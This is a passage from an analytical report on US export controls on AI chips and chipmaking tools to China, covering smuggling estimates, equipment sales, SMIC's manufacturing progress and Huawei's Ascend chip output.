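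Under one proposal, private companies and independent auditors could carry out checks on chips' locations within about a year. The most promising check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server nearby. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a chip in Johor answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it must be within 200 kilometers, since the signal has to travel both ways. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers from Singapore, would take at least 38 milliseconds to answer, and software could lengthen that time but not shorten it.

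This method would be cheap and would not require inspectors to enter a data center. It works only once a chip is installed and switched on, so it misses chips in shipment or storage. It also would not detect a prohibited rental, because a rented chip is where its owner says it is. To detect such rentals, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that auditors examine how much computing cloud companies provide to each customer.

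Other proposals include asking owners to return randomly chosen chips at short notice and sending inspectors to high-risk sites. Inspections are effective but expensive, and the Super Micro indictment alleges that the defendants deceived inspectors. Nvidia has deployed its own software, Fleet Intelligence, to help detect smuggling. BIS would still need staff to investigate whatever these systems found.

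### What the leaks were worth to Chinese buyers

The chips smuggled into China in 2024 may have been worth more than Nvidia's legal sales to Chinese data centers in the year that ended in January 2022, before the controls. At the US price of about $27,000 for an H100, 140,000 smuggled chips would be worth $3.8 billion. Nvidia's data center revenue in the earlier year was $10.6 billion, and China's share was around a fifth, or $2.1 billion.

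But demand had grown sharply in the meantime. Nvidia's data center revenue reached about $115 billion in the year that ended in January 2025. If China had kept its former share, it would have bought about $23 billion of chips, six times the estimated value of the smuggled ones. This comparison is better because it estimates what China would have bought without the rules. It may overstate the loss somewhat, because Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand.

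Smuggled chips also cost more. The Financial Times found that B200 servers sold in China for about 50 percent more than in the United States. If 140,000 smuggled H100s sold at the same markup in 2024, and Nvidia sold the million H20s that SemiAnalysis expected it to sell in China that year, Chinese buyers would have spent nearly $18 billion on the processing speed of about 290,000 H100s. The same money would have bought about 650,000 H100s at US prices.

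The result does not depend much on the number of smuggled chips, which is uncertain. With 10,000 smuggled chips, buyers would have received about 35 percent of the processing speed their money could have bought without the controls. With 300,000, they would have received about 50 percent. More smuggling gives China more computing power, but the markup still makes smuggled chips an expensive way to get it.

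Buyers who needed only a few of the newest chips did not have to wait long. The Financial Times found B200s widely available in China in May 2025, within about half a year of Nvidia's first large shipments. The controls thus did much more to limit how many of the newest chips Chinese companies could get than to keep those chips out. This limit matters for a company training large models, but a small buyer such as a weapons laboratory could probably afford the markup.

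Renting also weakened the controls, because a customer abroad could use the newest chips without paying a smuggler. But the United States keeps more control over rented chips than over smuggled ones, since it can cut off the data center's future supplies or require it to drop a customer, as it began to do in November 2026.

*Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026 by the American research firm Rhodium Group, modeled effective limits on smuggling and remote access, together with an end to H200 licenses. It found that these measures would double the American lead in computing power in 2027, which implies that Chinese companies would have roughly half as much as they otherwise would. This is a forecast, and ending H200 licenses accounts for part of the effect. Still, it suggests that Chinese companies get a large part of their computing power through channels that better enforcement,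 or rules with fewer gaps, could have restricted earlier.

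## Chipmaking equipment

BIS restricted chipmaking tools as well as chips because a country that cannot buy advanced chips can try to make them. These equipment controls were its main means of preventing advanced chip manufacturing in China. Chinese companies still spent more on foreign tools in 2024 than before the rules, and most of those purchases were legal.

### What the machines do

Fabs build each layer of a chip with deposition, lithography and etching machines. A lithography machine, or scanner, projects the pattern through a mask onto a light-sensitive coating over the newly deposited film. An etcher then removes the film wherever the coating does not protect it, usually with plasma, an electrically charged gas. Inspection and measurement tools check the width and alignment of the lines so engineers can catch faults before adding more layers.

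| Type of tool | Main foreign makers | Chinese makers |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands), Canon and Nikon (Japan) | SMEE, Yuliangsheng |
| Etching | Lam Research and Applied Materials (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | AMEC, Naura |
| Deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, ASM International (Netherlands) | Naura, Piotech |
| Inspection and measurement | KLA (US), Hitachi High-Tech (Japan) | Skyverse |

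Lithography takes nearly a quarter of the world's spending on chipmaking tools, according to Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?*

### Making 7 nm and 5 nm chips without EUV

A DUV immersion scanner can print lines as narrow as about 36 nm in a single exposure, with gaps of the same width, so the pattern repeats about every 72 nm. In TSMC's 7 nm process, the finest metal wires repeat about every 40 nm and the transistor fins about every 30 nm, so a fab without EUV needs additional patterning steps to make lines that close together.

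One method is self-aligned double patterning. The fab prints widely spaced lines and coats them with a thin film. It etches the film off the flat surfaces, which leaves a thin wall on each side of every line, and then removes the original lines. The remaining walls, two for each original line, serve as the mask for the next etch. Repeating the process gives four walls for each original line and could in theory reduce the spacing from 72 nm to 18 nm, finer than a 5 nm process needs. Huawei has filed patents on this quadruple version, according to Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026).

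The fab still needs extra, precisely aligned exposures to cut the lines to length. Every added step takes time and can ruin chips. If thirty extra steps each spoiled 1 percent of the chips, only 74 percent would survive. Chinese fabs have to use multi-patterning, but companies that can choose are abandoning it. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told analysts in July 2026 that memory makers were replacing it with "more cost-effective single-exposure EUV," according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*.

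TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) found that SMIC had used DUV machines to make a phone processor on N+3, its most advanced process, generally considered 5 nm class. TechInsights expected low yields if SMIC tried to make the much larger data center AI chips this way, because a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. American Affairs, a US policy journal, also describes "low and inconsistent yields" from DUV machines that SMIC has pushed beyond their intended capabilities.

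CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* judged that the equipment controls had effectively limited China's ability to go beyond 7 nm in the near term. Much of that effect came from the earlier Dutch block on EUV sales.

### Why tools for older chips stayed legal

The rules still allowed the export of most equipment for fabs making 28 nm chips. In the 2023 equipment rule, BIS wrote that it was focusing on "advanced-node" chips because of their importance to national security and did not want to disrupt existing supply chains. Older types of chips go into cars, appliances and industrial machines around the world. Fabs in China that make them were also among the toolmakers' biggest customers.

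Many machines can make both mature and advanced chips, which weakens this approach. The same immersion scanner can print a 28 nm chip, or a 7 nm chip with more passes. The control then depends on how the buyer uses the machine after delivery, which is hard to verify.

SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole* describes two Chinese fab buildings joined by a bridge that carries wafers. One was on the Entity List and worked on advanced chips, while the other officially ran only older processes and could import tools that could also make advanced chips. SemiAnalysis inferred that the two shared equipment or production, which is plausible but not proven. SemiAnalysis also estimated that a network of fabs linked to Huawei would spend $7.3 billion on foreign tools in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

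The rules also came too late to affect machines already in China. SMIC used American tools it had bought before October 2022 to make the 7 nm processor in a Huawei phone released in 2023, according to Fortune (2024). SMIC lost much of its American support after the rule took effect, when Applied Materials and Lam Research withdrew staff from China and ASML told its American employees to stop working with Chinese customers. But Dutch and Japanese engineers could still service many of the machines, including SMIC's scanners, which are the hardest tools to replace.

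### Toolmakers' sales to China

The world's five largest chip toolmakers (ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron) sold $38 billion of equipment and services to China in 2024, about 39 percent of their total sales. That was 66 percent more than in 2022, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. ASML sold most of its immersion scanners to China in 2024.

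The companies' accounts show that sales did not rise everywhere at once.

| Sales to China | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML (year to December) | €2.9 billion | €7.3 billion | €10.2 billion |
| Applied Materials (year to October) | $7.3 billion | $7.2 billion | $10.1 billion |
| Lam Research (year to June) | $5.4 billion | $4.5 billion | $6.3 billion |

Lam's sales to China fell by about a sixth in the first fiscal year affected by the October 2022 rule, while ASML's more than doubled in 2023. ASML said that many of its 2023 deliveries to China were for orders from 2022 or earlier that it could not fill while demand elsewhere was high. Some of the increase would therefore have happened without the rules.

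Chinese buyers also had plenty of warning that allied governments would follow the United States. The American, Dutch and Japanese governments reached an understanding in January 2023. Pan reported early that year, in *Chinese chip firms stockpile equipment ahead of US-Japan-Netherlands agreement*, that Chinese companies were rushing to buy tools and spare parts. Japan and the Netherlands announced their plans in March, four and six months before their respective license requirements began. The Dutch government then let ASML keep shipping the affected machines until the end of the year. Chinese companies thus had almost 15 months after the first American rule to buy ASML's better immersion scanners.

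In Chinese customs figures, imports of chipmaking equipment dipped before the rush. Imports in the first seven months of the year fell from $21.6 billion in 2022 to $18 billion in 2023, then reached nearly $26 billion in 2024, according to Mobile World Live's *China chipmaking equipment imports soar*. Cao reported in *China sees surge in value of semiconductor-manufacturing equipment orders* that imports in October 2023 were $4.3 billion, up from $2.4 billion a year earlier.

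### The Joint Research Centre study

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, examines whether the American controls caused this increase. It uses monthly exports from January 2017 to August 2024 by the United States, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia, though the figures for some of these end earlier. The paper covers 32 product codes: 17 for equipment, 13 for chips and two for wafers. The American controls affected five of the equipment codes and 11 of the chip codes.

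The study makes three comparisons to filter out other changes in trade. Suppose Japan's exports of a controlled type of tool to China double, while its exports of that type to other countries grow by 25 percent. Exports to China have then risen 60 percent relative to exports elsewhere (2 ÷ 1.25 = 1.6). But China may be buying more of everything from Japan. If Japan's exports of uncontrolled products to China also rose 20 percent relative to those to other countries, dividing 1.6 by 1.2 gives 1.33, so the estimated effect of the controls is a 33 percent increase.

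BIS controlled different products in four rounds between June 2020 and November 2023. Products already under control are a poor comparison for those controlled later, because trade in them may still be adjusting. The economists therefore ran a second version, a staggered difference-in-differences, which compares newly controlled products only with those BIS had not yet controlled or never did, and estimates the effect month by month. They found no significant difference in trends before the controls, which supports the comparison.

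| Exports to China | Estimated effect of US controls |
|---|---|
| US chips | −21% |
| US equipment | No significant change |
| Equipment from the other six economies | +66.2%, or about $11.45 billion a year |
| EU equipment | +139% |
| Singaporean equipment | +94% |
| Japanese equipment | +65% |
| Taiwanese equipment | −38% |

The evidence for the increase in equipment is much stronger than the evidence for the fall in US chip exports, which is significant only at the 10 percent level. The increase was small at first and grew after about eight months. The study attributes a 28 percent rise to the October 2022 round and a 74.2 percent rise to the round that took effect in November 2023. It calculates that the controls helped foreign toolmakers about as much as a 13 percent export subsidy would have.

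The results show that China bought far more equipment from American allies, but not whether this included tools that BIS had restricted. Customs code 8486.20 covers chipmaking machines in general, including both advanced scanners and basic etchers for old chips. BIS defines its controls by technical features, such as a scanner's alignment error, that customs codes do not capture. Bonnet and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate types of machine in their data. Permitted tools could account for most of the increase.

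The central estimate for US equipment exports is a rise of 19 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of about 5 percent to a rise of 49 percent. The results also do not look like Chinese fabs mainly replaced American machines with Dutch and Japanese ones, which should have reduced US exports. American suppliers lost market share, but the market was growing quickly.

Some of the equipment that the study counts as foreign was probably American. Trade figures record where a machine was shipped from, and Applied Materials and Lam have factories in Singapore and Malaysia. KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* describes purchases of this kind. Part of Singapore's 94 percent increase may therefore be sales by American companies.

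### Stockpiling or new factories

A surge in Chinese demand specifically for chipmaking tools could distort the study's main comparison. China was building many new fabs with state money at the time, and they needed equipment regardless of US policy. When Bonnet and colleagues allowed for changes in China's demand across each broader customs category, the estimated increase in equipment exports fell from 66 to 37 percent. General growth in Chinese demand for chipmaking tools may explain a large part of the main result, though apparently not all of it.

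Stockpiling probably explains much of the rest. Chinese companies had reason to fear further controls, and some had stockpiled before. SMIC, for example, was building up tools and parts as early as 2020, according to KrASIA's *China's SMIC stockpiles chip equipment to counter US restrictions*. The increase also strengthened as the Japanese and Dutch controls approached, which is consistent with stockpiling.

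ASML's machine sales to China fell from an average of about €2.2 billion a quarter in 2024 to about €0.9 billion, or 14 percent of its machine sales, in the second quarter of 2026. A drop would be expected if buyers had been stockpiling, but tighter Dutch and American controls since late 2024 may also have contributed. According to Fortune (2025), Applied Materials reported a 25 percent fall in quarterly revenue from China in early 2025, soon after the December 2024 rules.

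Stockpiling explains only part of the buying. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) reports that ASML expected China to provide about 20 percent of its sales in 2026 and said new Chinese fabs would support demand in 2027 and beyond. The rules probably led Chinese companies to make many purchases earlier than they otherwise would have. Buying early still helped them get around the purpose of the controls, since an immersion scanner bought for a 28 nm fab can later help make 7 nm chips.

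Bonnet and colleagues also found no large or lasting decline in chip production in China after the controls. Their figures combine simple and advanced chips, so growth in older types could hide a shortfall in the advanced ones BIS wanted to restrict.

### Chinese toolmakers

Chinese fabs have replaced many foreign tools for etching, deposition, polishing and measurement with domestic ones, according to Nikkei Asia's interviews with industry executives. The domestic tools help with multi-patterning, which adds many deposition and etching steps. China's leading toolmakers reported record earnings in 2025, according to FT Chinese's *China's surging chip tool imports from south-east Asia*.

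Chinese toolmakers are still far from replacing all imports. Japan and the Netherlands alone shipped more than $77 billion of chipmaking equipment to China between 2020 and 2025, FT Chinese reports. Chinese toolmakers also depend on foreign parts. Those on the Entity List cannot get American components, but European and Japanese suppliers can provide many of the replacements, according to KrASIA.

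The controls gave Chinese fabs a strong reason to try domestic tools. Before 2022, a fab that could buy a proven American etcher had little to gain by risking its output on a new Chinese one. Once it could no longer count on getting the American machine or having it serviced, the risk was worth taking, and the Chinese supplier gained the experience it needed to improve.

It is harder to say how much faster this made China's progress. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* compares chipmaking equipment with electric vehicles, an industry in which China advanced rapidly without comparable foreign controls. Tesla's Shanghai factory now gets more than 95 percent of its parts locally. CSIS argues that chipmaking tools lagged behind cars mainly because they are much more complex. China's success with cars suggests that free access to American tools would not have stopped it from developing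 its own, although Chinese toolmakers would have had fewer willing customers.

### Domestic lithography machines

Chinese toolmakers are furthest behind in lithography. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing an immersion scanner from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company founded in 2022. The newspaper compared it to a 2008 ASML model, according to Tom's Hardware, and said SMIC aimed to use it in production from 2027. The scanner is designed for 28 nm chips, but SMIC uses multi-patterning to make 7 nm-class chips with it.

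China appears to have started producing its own immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) chipmaking tools in 2026. The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* first reported this in July, and The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) named the manufacturer as the state-backed Shanghai Aishengna. Reuters reported that Aishengna aimed to produce about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. In September, the Financial Times reported that Yuliangsheng expected to produce 12 by the end of the year. These counts may overlap, because Aishengna had reportedly absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng (TrendForce, *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026*, 2026).

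Even 12 machines would be only about a tenth of the roughly 130 immersion scanners ASML sells each year. The Chinese machines are also less productive. UBS analysts estimate that Chinese lithography is at about the level ASML reached in 2004. Fabs including SMIC have bought the Chinese machines for testing but still use ASML's for production.

The machines are also not entirely Chinese. Yuliangsheng uses projection lenses made by the German company Zeiss, according to two people who spoke to the Financial Times. Zeiss says that it sells lithography optics only to ASML, and industry insiders suggested that the lenses could have come from China's secondary market. Light sources are another weak point. Huawei is investing in Chinese suppliers of lenses and light sources and helping to get the finished machines into fabs.

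Chinese EUV machines are much further off. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret project in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. According to the copy of the report on SemiWiki, Huawei coordinated the companies and institutes involved, and one person said the aim was to make advanced chips on entirely Chinese machines.

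American officials have also suspected that one of ASML's own EUV systems reached China. Asia Times, citing Bloomberg, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick questioned the company's executives about this in private meetings that began in April 2026. Officials said they had information about exports of related equipment but did not disclose it. ASML has dismissed such claims as unfounded rumors.

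### Stocks of machines and parts

China has about 343 immersion scanners, including 270 ASML machines that can make 7 nm chips, according to a report described in *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (Shilov, 2026). About 350 are in operation, according to *Lithography War*, by the pseudonymous lithography specialist @lithos_graphein (2026). At 20 new machines a year, Chinese manufacturers would need about 17 years to replace them all, even if each new machine were as good as an old one.

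China's two largest memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, have reportedly stockpiled enough ASML scanners for three years of expansion, according to TNW's *China's answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports*. The article summarizes a September 2026 Financial Times investigation by Eleanor Olcott and Zijing Wu, who relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. TNW did not verify their reporting or explain how the three-year figure was calculated, and TrendForce's summary of the same investigation omits it. The claim concerns memory companies, so it does not show that SMIC has a similar reserve for making processors.

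Three years' worth of scanners would soften a ban on new sales but would not protect China from a ban on parts and service. Scanners need regular maintenance, and many of their parts are hard to copy. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in April 2026, would ban sales of immersion scanners to all of China. By late November, according to @lithos_graphein, senators had attached to the annual defense bill a version that would also ban servicing. Tom's Hardware reports that former ASML chief executive Peter Wennink has said the company can service most Chinese machines, but not with American spare parts.

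ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October 2026 that the bill would speed up the development of Chinese competitors. ASML has a reason to oppose the bill, since it would lose sales, but Bernstein analyst Lin Qingyuan made a similar argument. Lin told the Financial Times that restrictions could push Chinese fabs to work more closely with local scanner makers, though he expected Chinese machines to take several years to approach ASML's productivity. If ASML stopped servicing its scanners before then, Chinese fabs could lose output much faster than domestic manufacturers could replace it, depending on how many spare parts the fabs had stored.

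## Advanced processors made by SMIC and Huawei

Less than a year after the October 2022 rule, Huawei began selling a phone with a 7 nm processor made in China. BIS had set the rule's threshold at 16 or 14 nm, so the chip was much more advanced than the rule was meant to allow. Since then, SMIC has improved its process and Huawei has built a large AI chip business. How far the rules have succeeded in preventing advanced manufacturing depends on how many such chips Chinese fabs make, how much they cost to make, and how many the fabs would have made without the rules.

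### The Mate 60 processor

Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro on August 29, 2023, while Commerce Secretary Raimondo was visiting China. TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to study how they were made, identified the phone's processor as the first commercial product of SMIC's second-generation 7 nm process, N+2. Huawei's chip design subsidiary, HiSilicon, had put a 5G modem on the same chip as the processor. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* judged the design at least equal to the best Western phone chips of the 7 nm era.

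The October 2022 rule restricted SMIC's suppliers rather than SMIC itself. According to CSIS, the rule was meant to push Chinese chipmaking back to a level before 14 nm by cutting off spare parts, maintenance and advice, but SMIC's chipmaking advanced instead.

However, SMIC had done much of the work before the rule. It had been developing N+2 since at least early 2020. By July 2022, and possibly a year earlier, it was selling chips made on its first 7 nm process, N+1. These chips were for cryptocurrency mining and were easier to make than phone processors, which need a lot of dense on-chip memory. BIS was therefore trying to reverse something SMIC had already achieved, at least in a simple form.

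SMIC also had most of the machines it needed. It had offered 14 nm production since 2019, and industry sources told CSIS that a fab can sometimes reuse more than 90 percent of its equipment when it moves from one of these nodes to the next. Under the Entity List terms set for SMIC in December 2020, license applications faced a presumption of denial only for items "uniquely required" at 10 nm and below. Few machines apart from EUV scanners fit that description, because most others also work at 14 nm. Between November 2020 and April 2021, BIS approved 188 licenses worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's suppliers, according to a Reuters analysis cited by CSIS. BIS did not typically refuse applications for SMIC's most advanced fabs until after August 2021.

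Some equipment reached SMIC illegally. The Congressional Research Service reports that in February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million over 56 shipments to SMIC through a South Korean subsidiary. The equipment was worth about $126 million, much less than the licensed sales. The Mate 60 processor is therefore strong evidence that the controls came too late to stop 7 nm production, but weaker evidence that they would have failed if the United States had imposed them in 2019.

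### Yield, volume and cost

A teardown can identify the process SMIC used but not the share of its chips that were defective. Industry sources told CSIS in 2023 that about 50 percent of SMIC's 7 nm chips worked, whereas TSMC had reached 76 percent in 2017, early in its own 7 nm production. One source put SMIC's combined capacity for 14 nm and 7 nm chips at 35,000 wafers a month, about a third of it for 7 nm.

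If each wafer holds 550 phone processors, as CSIS assumes, a third of that capacity would produce about 38 million working chips a year at a 50 percent yield. Huawei expected to sell around 20 million phones with the new processor in 2023, and industry analysts expected sales of 60 million phones in 2024. SMIC could therefore supply a substantial phone business, though one much smaller than Huawei's in 2019, when it sold 240 million phones. Raimondo told a House committee in September 2023 that the government had no evidence SMIC could make 7 nm chips "at scale." Tens of millions of chips a year would be a small output for TSMC, but far more than a laboratory demonstration.

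The low yield did not make the phone uneconomic either. CSIS assumed a price of $10,000 a wafer, based on what Apple paid TSMC. At that price, each working chip would cost about $36, compared with about $24 at TSMC's yield. SMIC's wafers probably cost more because of the extra patterning steps, but even doubling the wafer price would add only $36 to the cost of a phone that sold for nearly $1,000.

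Yield matters much more for AI chips because they are larger. The main piece of silicon, or die, in Huawei's Ascend 910B measures about 665 square millimeters, roughly six times the area of the Mate 60 processor. If defects fall at random and half of all phone-sized areas have none, only about 1.6 percent (0.5⁶) of areas six times as large will have none. Actual yields are higher because an AI chip contains many identical cores and can be sold with the faulty ones switched off. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the yield on Huawei's AI chips had reached nearly 40 percent, up from about 20 percent a year earlier. If that is right, SMIC's process became much more reliable while the controls were in force.

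### Progress since 2023

SMIC took more than two years to bring out its next process, N+3. TechInsights' *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025) found that the processor in a laptop Huawei released in May 2025 used the same N+2 process as the Mate 60, not a new 5 nm process as rumored. N+3 appeared in November 2025, in the Kirin 9030 processor of Huawei's Mate 80 phones. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the process in December and found it much less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. As of December 2026, N+3 is the most advanced Chinese process that a teardown has confirmed.

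The common description of N+3 as "5 nm class" is therefore generous. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), a study from SemiAnalysis's teardown laboratory, measured its density at 113.4 million transistors per square millimeter, compared with 107.7 million for TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process. Both figures are weighted averages for two standard types of circuit, so they compare the processes rather than particular chips.

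SMIC pays more to reach this density because its finest wires repeat every 32.5 nm, which requires self-aligned quadruple patterning. The corresponding wires on N6 are about 40 nm apart and need only double patterning. SMIC's wires are even closer together than the 36 nm of Intel's newest laptop processors, but this comparison covers only one of more than a dozen layers, and Intel's process is far denser overall.

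The finished processor performs about as well as those in the best Android phones of three years earlier, and it uses a lot of power. Apple's low-power core does 20 percent more work on a standard integer test than Huawei's fastest core, while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5. That is more than five times as much work per watt. Some of this difference comes from Apple's better core design rather than SMIC's manufacturing.

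SMIC's N+3 process shrank the height of its basic circuit cells and the spacing between transistor gates by 9.5 percent each. This fits about 22 percent more transistors in a given area, a gain that took 27 months. TSMC's move from 7 nm to 5 nm took about two years and raised density by about 80 percent, according to TSMC's own figures. One would expect a fab limited to DUV to fall behind in this way.

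Yield on N+3 is uncertain, though TechInsights analyst Rajesh Krishnamurthy expected difficulties with it, according to Parameter. SMIC does not publish its capacity by node, but CSIS's sources expected SMIC to reach 50,000 wafers a month for 14 nm and 7 nm chips by the end of 2024. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that SMIC planned to double its 7 nm capacity in 2026, and that three fabs dedicated to Huawei's AI chips would open by the end of that year. Chinese fabs have missed such targets before.

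SMIC is also no longer the only company with the technology, because it is licensing N+2 and N+3 to the foundry group Hua Hong at the Chinese government's direction, according to STEEL Team and colleagues. The Congressional Research Service reports that industry experts told BIS about fabs where Huawei had built its AI chips, but BIS did not add the fabs to the Entity List. If it had, suppliers would not have had to find out whether the fabs made advanced chips.

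### LogicFolding

In May 2026 Huawei announced the tau scaling law, a way to improve its processors without finer manufacturing. (Tau stands for the time that signals take to move through a system.) In an ordinary processor, signals travel sideways along wires that can be long compared with the transistors they connect. Huawei's main technique, LogicFolding, divides a block of circuits between two dies and bonds them with very dense copper connections, so a signal can take a short vertical route. Shorter wires use less power and allow faster operation. *Huawei's Tau Scaling Law* (Cao, 2026) reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, described the approach as crucial for the company's survival without EUV.

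The first LogicFolding chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, came out in September 2026. Huawei says the phone that introduced it performs 42 percent better overall than its predecessor, according to TechNode (2026). The technology channel Geekerwan had a laboratory cut the chip open. Bùi reports the results in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*. Most of the computing circuits sit on an N+3 die, and the cache memory and external connections sit on an N+2 die, though neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed which processes they used. About 80,000 vertical channels carry power and signals through the lower die and take up around 8 percent of its usable area.

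The chip shows that the technique works in a product on sale. Huawei makes the larger claim that it can match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031, according to *Huawei's 'chip queen' unveils Tau Scaling Law* (Stan, 2026). That density figure counts the transistors in every layer of the stack but the area of only one. STEEL Team and colleagues applied the same method to AMD's MI450X, an American AI chip that also stacks its dies, and got 460 million transistors per square millimeter in 2026, compared with Huawei's 2031 target of 295 million. Foreign companies can stack chips too, and they start with denser ones. Stacking also takes two advanced dies per processor, which uses more of the output of China's few advanced fabs.

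### The gap with TSMC

One way to measure China's lag is to ask when TSMC began volume production of a process comparable to SMIC's best.

| Date | SMIC's best process in a product | TSMC's best process in volume production | TSMC's equivalent of SMIC's process | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | N+1 | 4 nm | 7 nm, spring 2018 | About 4½ years |
| August 2023 | N+2 | 3 nm | 7 nm, spring 2018 | About 5 years |
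| November 2025 | N+3 | 2 nm, just starting | N6, late 2020 | About 5 years |
| December 2026 | N+3 | 2 nm | N6, late 2020 | About 6 years |

By this measure the gap grew by about a year and a half under the rules, but that result depends heavily on treating SMIC's mining chips as the starting point. The most advanced phone processor SMIC had made by October 2022 was 14 nm, and TSMC had reached the comparable 16 nm level in 2015. Judged by complex processors, SMIC was seven years behind in 2022 and has since caught up slightly, which explains how CSIS could write in 2023 that the gap had shrunk.

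Both versions put China about six years behind in late 2026. The controls did not force SMIC back to processes less advanced than 14 nm, but SMIC has not matched the processes TSMC was using when BIS issued the first rule. It also still depends on foreign equipment. Industry experts told CSIS in 2023 that Chinese toolmakers could supply less than 10 percent of the types of advanced machine a 7 nm fab needs. The toolmakers have improved since then.

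### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

For some years, Huawei's largest source of AI chips was TSMC in Taiwan, which could not legally make advanced chips for Huawei after 2020 without a US license. In October 2024, TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC. TSMC told the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a matching design. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025.

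Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, writes in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through a shell company before the supply ended in 2024. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the RAND Corporation, estimated the number at almost 3 million. The more powerful Ascend 910C combines two dies in one package, so 2 million dies are enough for 1 million 910Cs, minus those that fail in packaging.

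SMIC's contribution was much smaller at first. The Financial Times reported that Huawei made 200,000 910Bs in 2024 and planned to make 300,000 more in 2025, along with 100,000 910Cs. That comes to 700,000 dies, since each 910C contains two. Even if SMIC had made all of them, TSMC would have supplied about 74 percent of all the dies Huawei had by the end of 2025. TSMC's share may be higher, because some of those chips probably used its dies. TechInsights found TSMC dies in 910C samples as late as October 2025.

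Huawei got millions of dies from TSMC in Taiwan, a serious failure of the aim of denying China advanced chips. Enforcement was at fault, since the foreign direct product rule already covered the dies but TSMC did not identify the real customer. Huawei's need for these dies also suggests that SMIC could not make enough, which is a more favorable sign for the aim of preventing advanced manufacturing in China. Counting every Ascend chip as Chinese-made would therefore overestimate what Chinese fabs can do.

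In May 2025 BIS said that Huawei had probably violated US controls in developing its Ascend chips, and warned that using the chips could also violate them. The warning might deter buyers outside China but was unlikely to reduce sales within the country.

### How many AI chips Huawei makes

Huawei does not publish its output, and outside estimates for the same year differ by a factor of four. The Commerce Department told Congress in mid-2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Miller attributes the figure to Commerce Secretary Lutnick, while news reports at the time attributed it to Jeffrey Kessler, head of BIS. SemiAnalysis and the press, citing people familiar with Huawei's plans, gave higher estimates.

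| Source of the estimate | What it covers | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Times, February 2025 | Huawei's plan for 2025 | 400,000 chips (100,000 of them 910Cs) |
| Commerce Department, June 2025 | Production capacity in 2025 | 200,000 chips or fewer |
| SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | All Ascend chips in 2025 | About 800,000 |
| Bloomberg, September 2025 | Huawei's plan for 2026 | 600,000 910Cs; up to 1.6 million dies in all |
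| White House officials, reported by Bloomberg, December 2025 | Capacity for 910Cs in 2026 | A few million |

Some of the disagreement comes from counting different things. Each 910C chip contains two dies, so the same output can be reported as 600,000 chips or 1.2 million dies. An estimate of what Chinese fabs can manufacture will also be lower than an estimate of what Huawei can assemble from stored TSMC dies. The Commerce Department's figure is more plausible if it covers only Chinese-made dies, but the public testimony left unclear whether it does.

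Even so, the two official estimates are hard to reconcile, because they imply that capacity would grow at least tenfold within a year. Each also suited a policy argument being made at the time. The low estimate supported the position that the controls were working. The high one circulated as the White House decided to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, which made more sense if Huawei could soon supply the market itself. A few million 910Cs would need at least 4 million dies, more than twice the highest figure Bloomberg had reported for Huawei's plans.

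Huawei's chip revenue offers a rough check on these production estimates. Huawei expects about $12 billion in chip revenue in 2026, up 60 percent from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to China Money Network, which summarizes a Fox News article. If all the 2025 revenue came from 200,000 AI chips, they sold for an average of $37,500, well above the roughly $27,000 that an H100 costs in the United States. With 800,000 chips, the average would have been about $9,400, which seems low for chips in such demand. At $20,000 each, Huawei would have sold 375,000 chips in 2025, close to the plan that the Financial Times reported. At the same price, the 2026 forecast would mean 600,000 chips, which matches Bloomberg's figure for the 910C. However, the revenue may include other kinds of chip, and Huawei may sell chips in a later year than it makes them.

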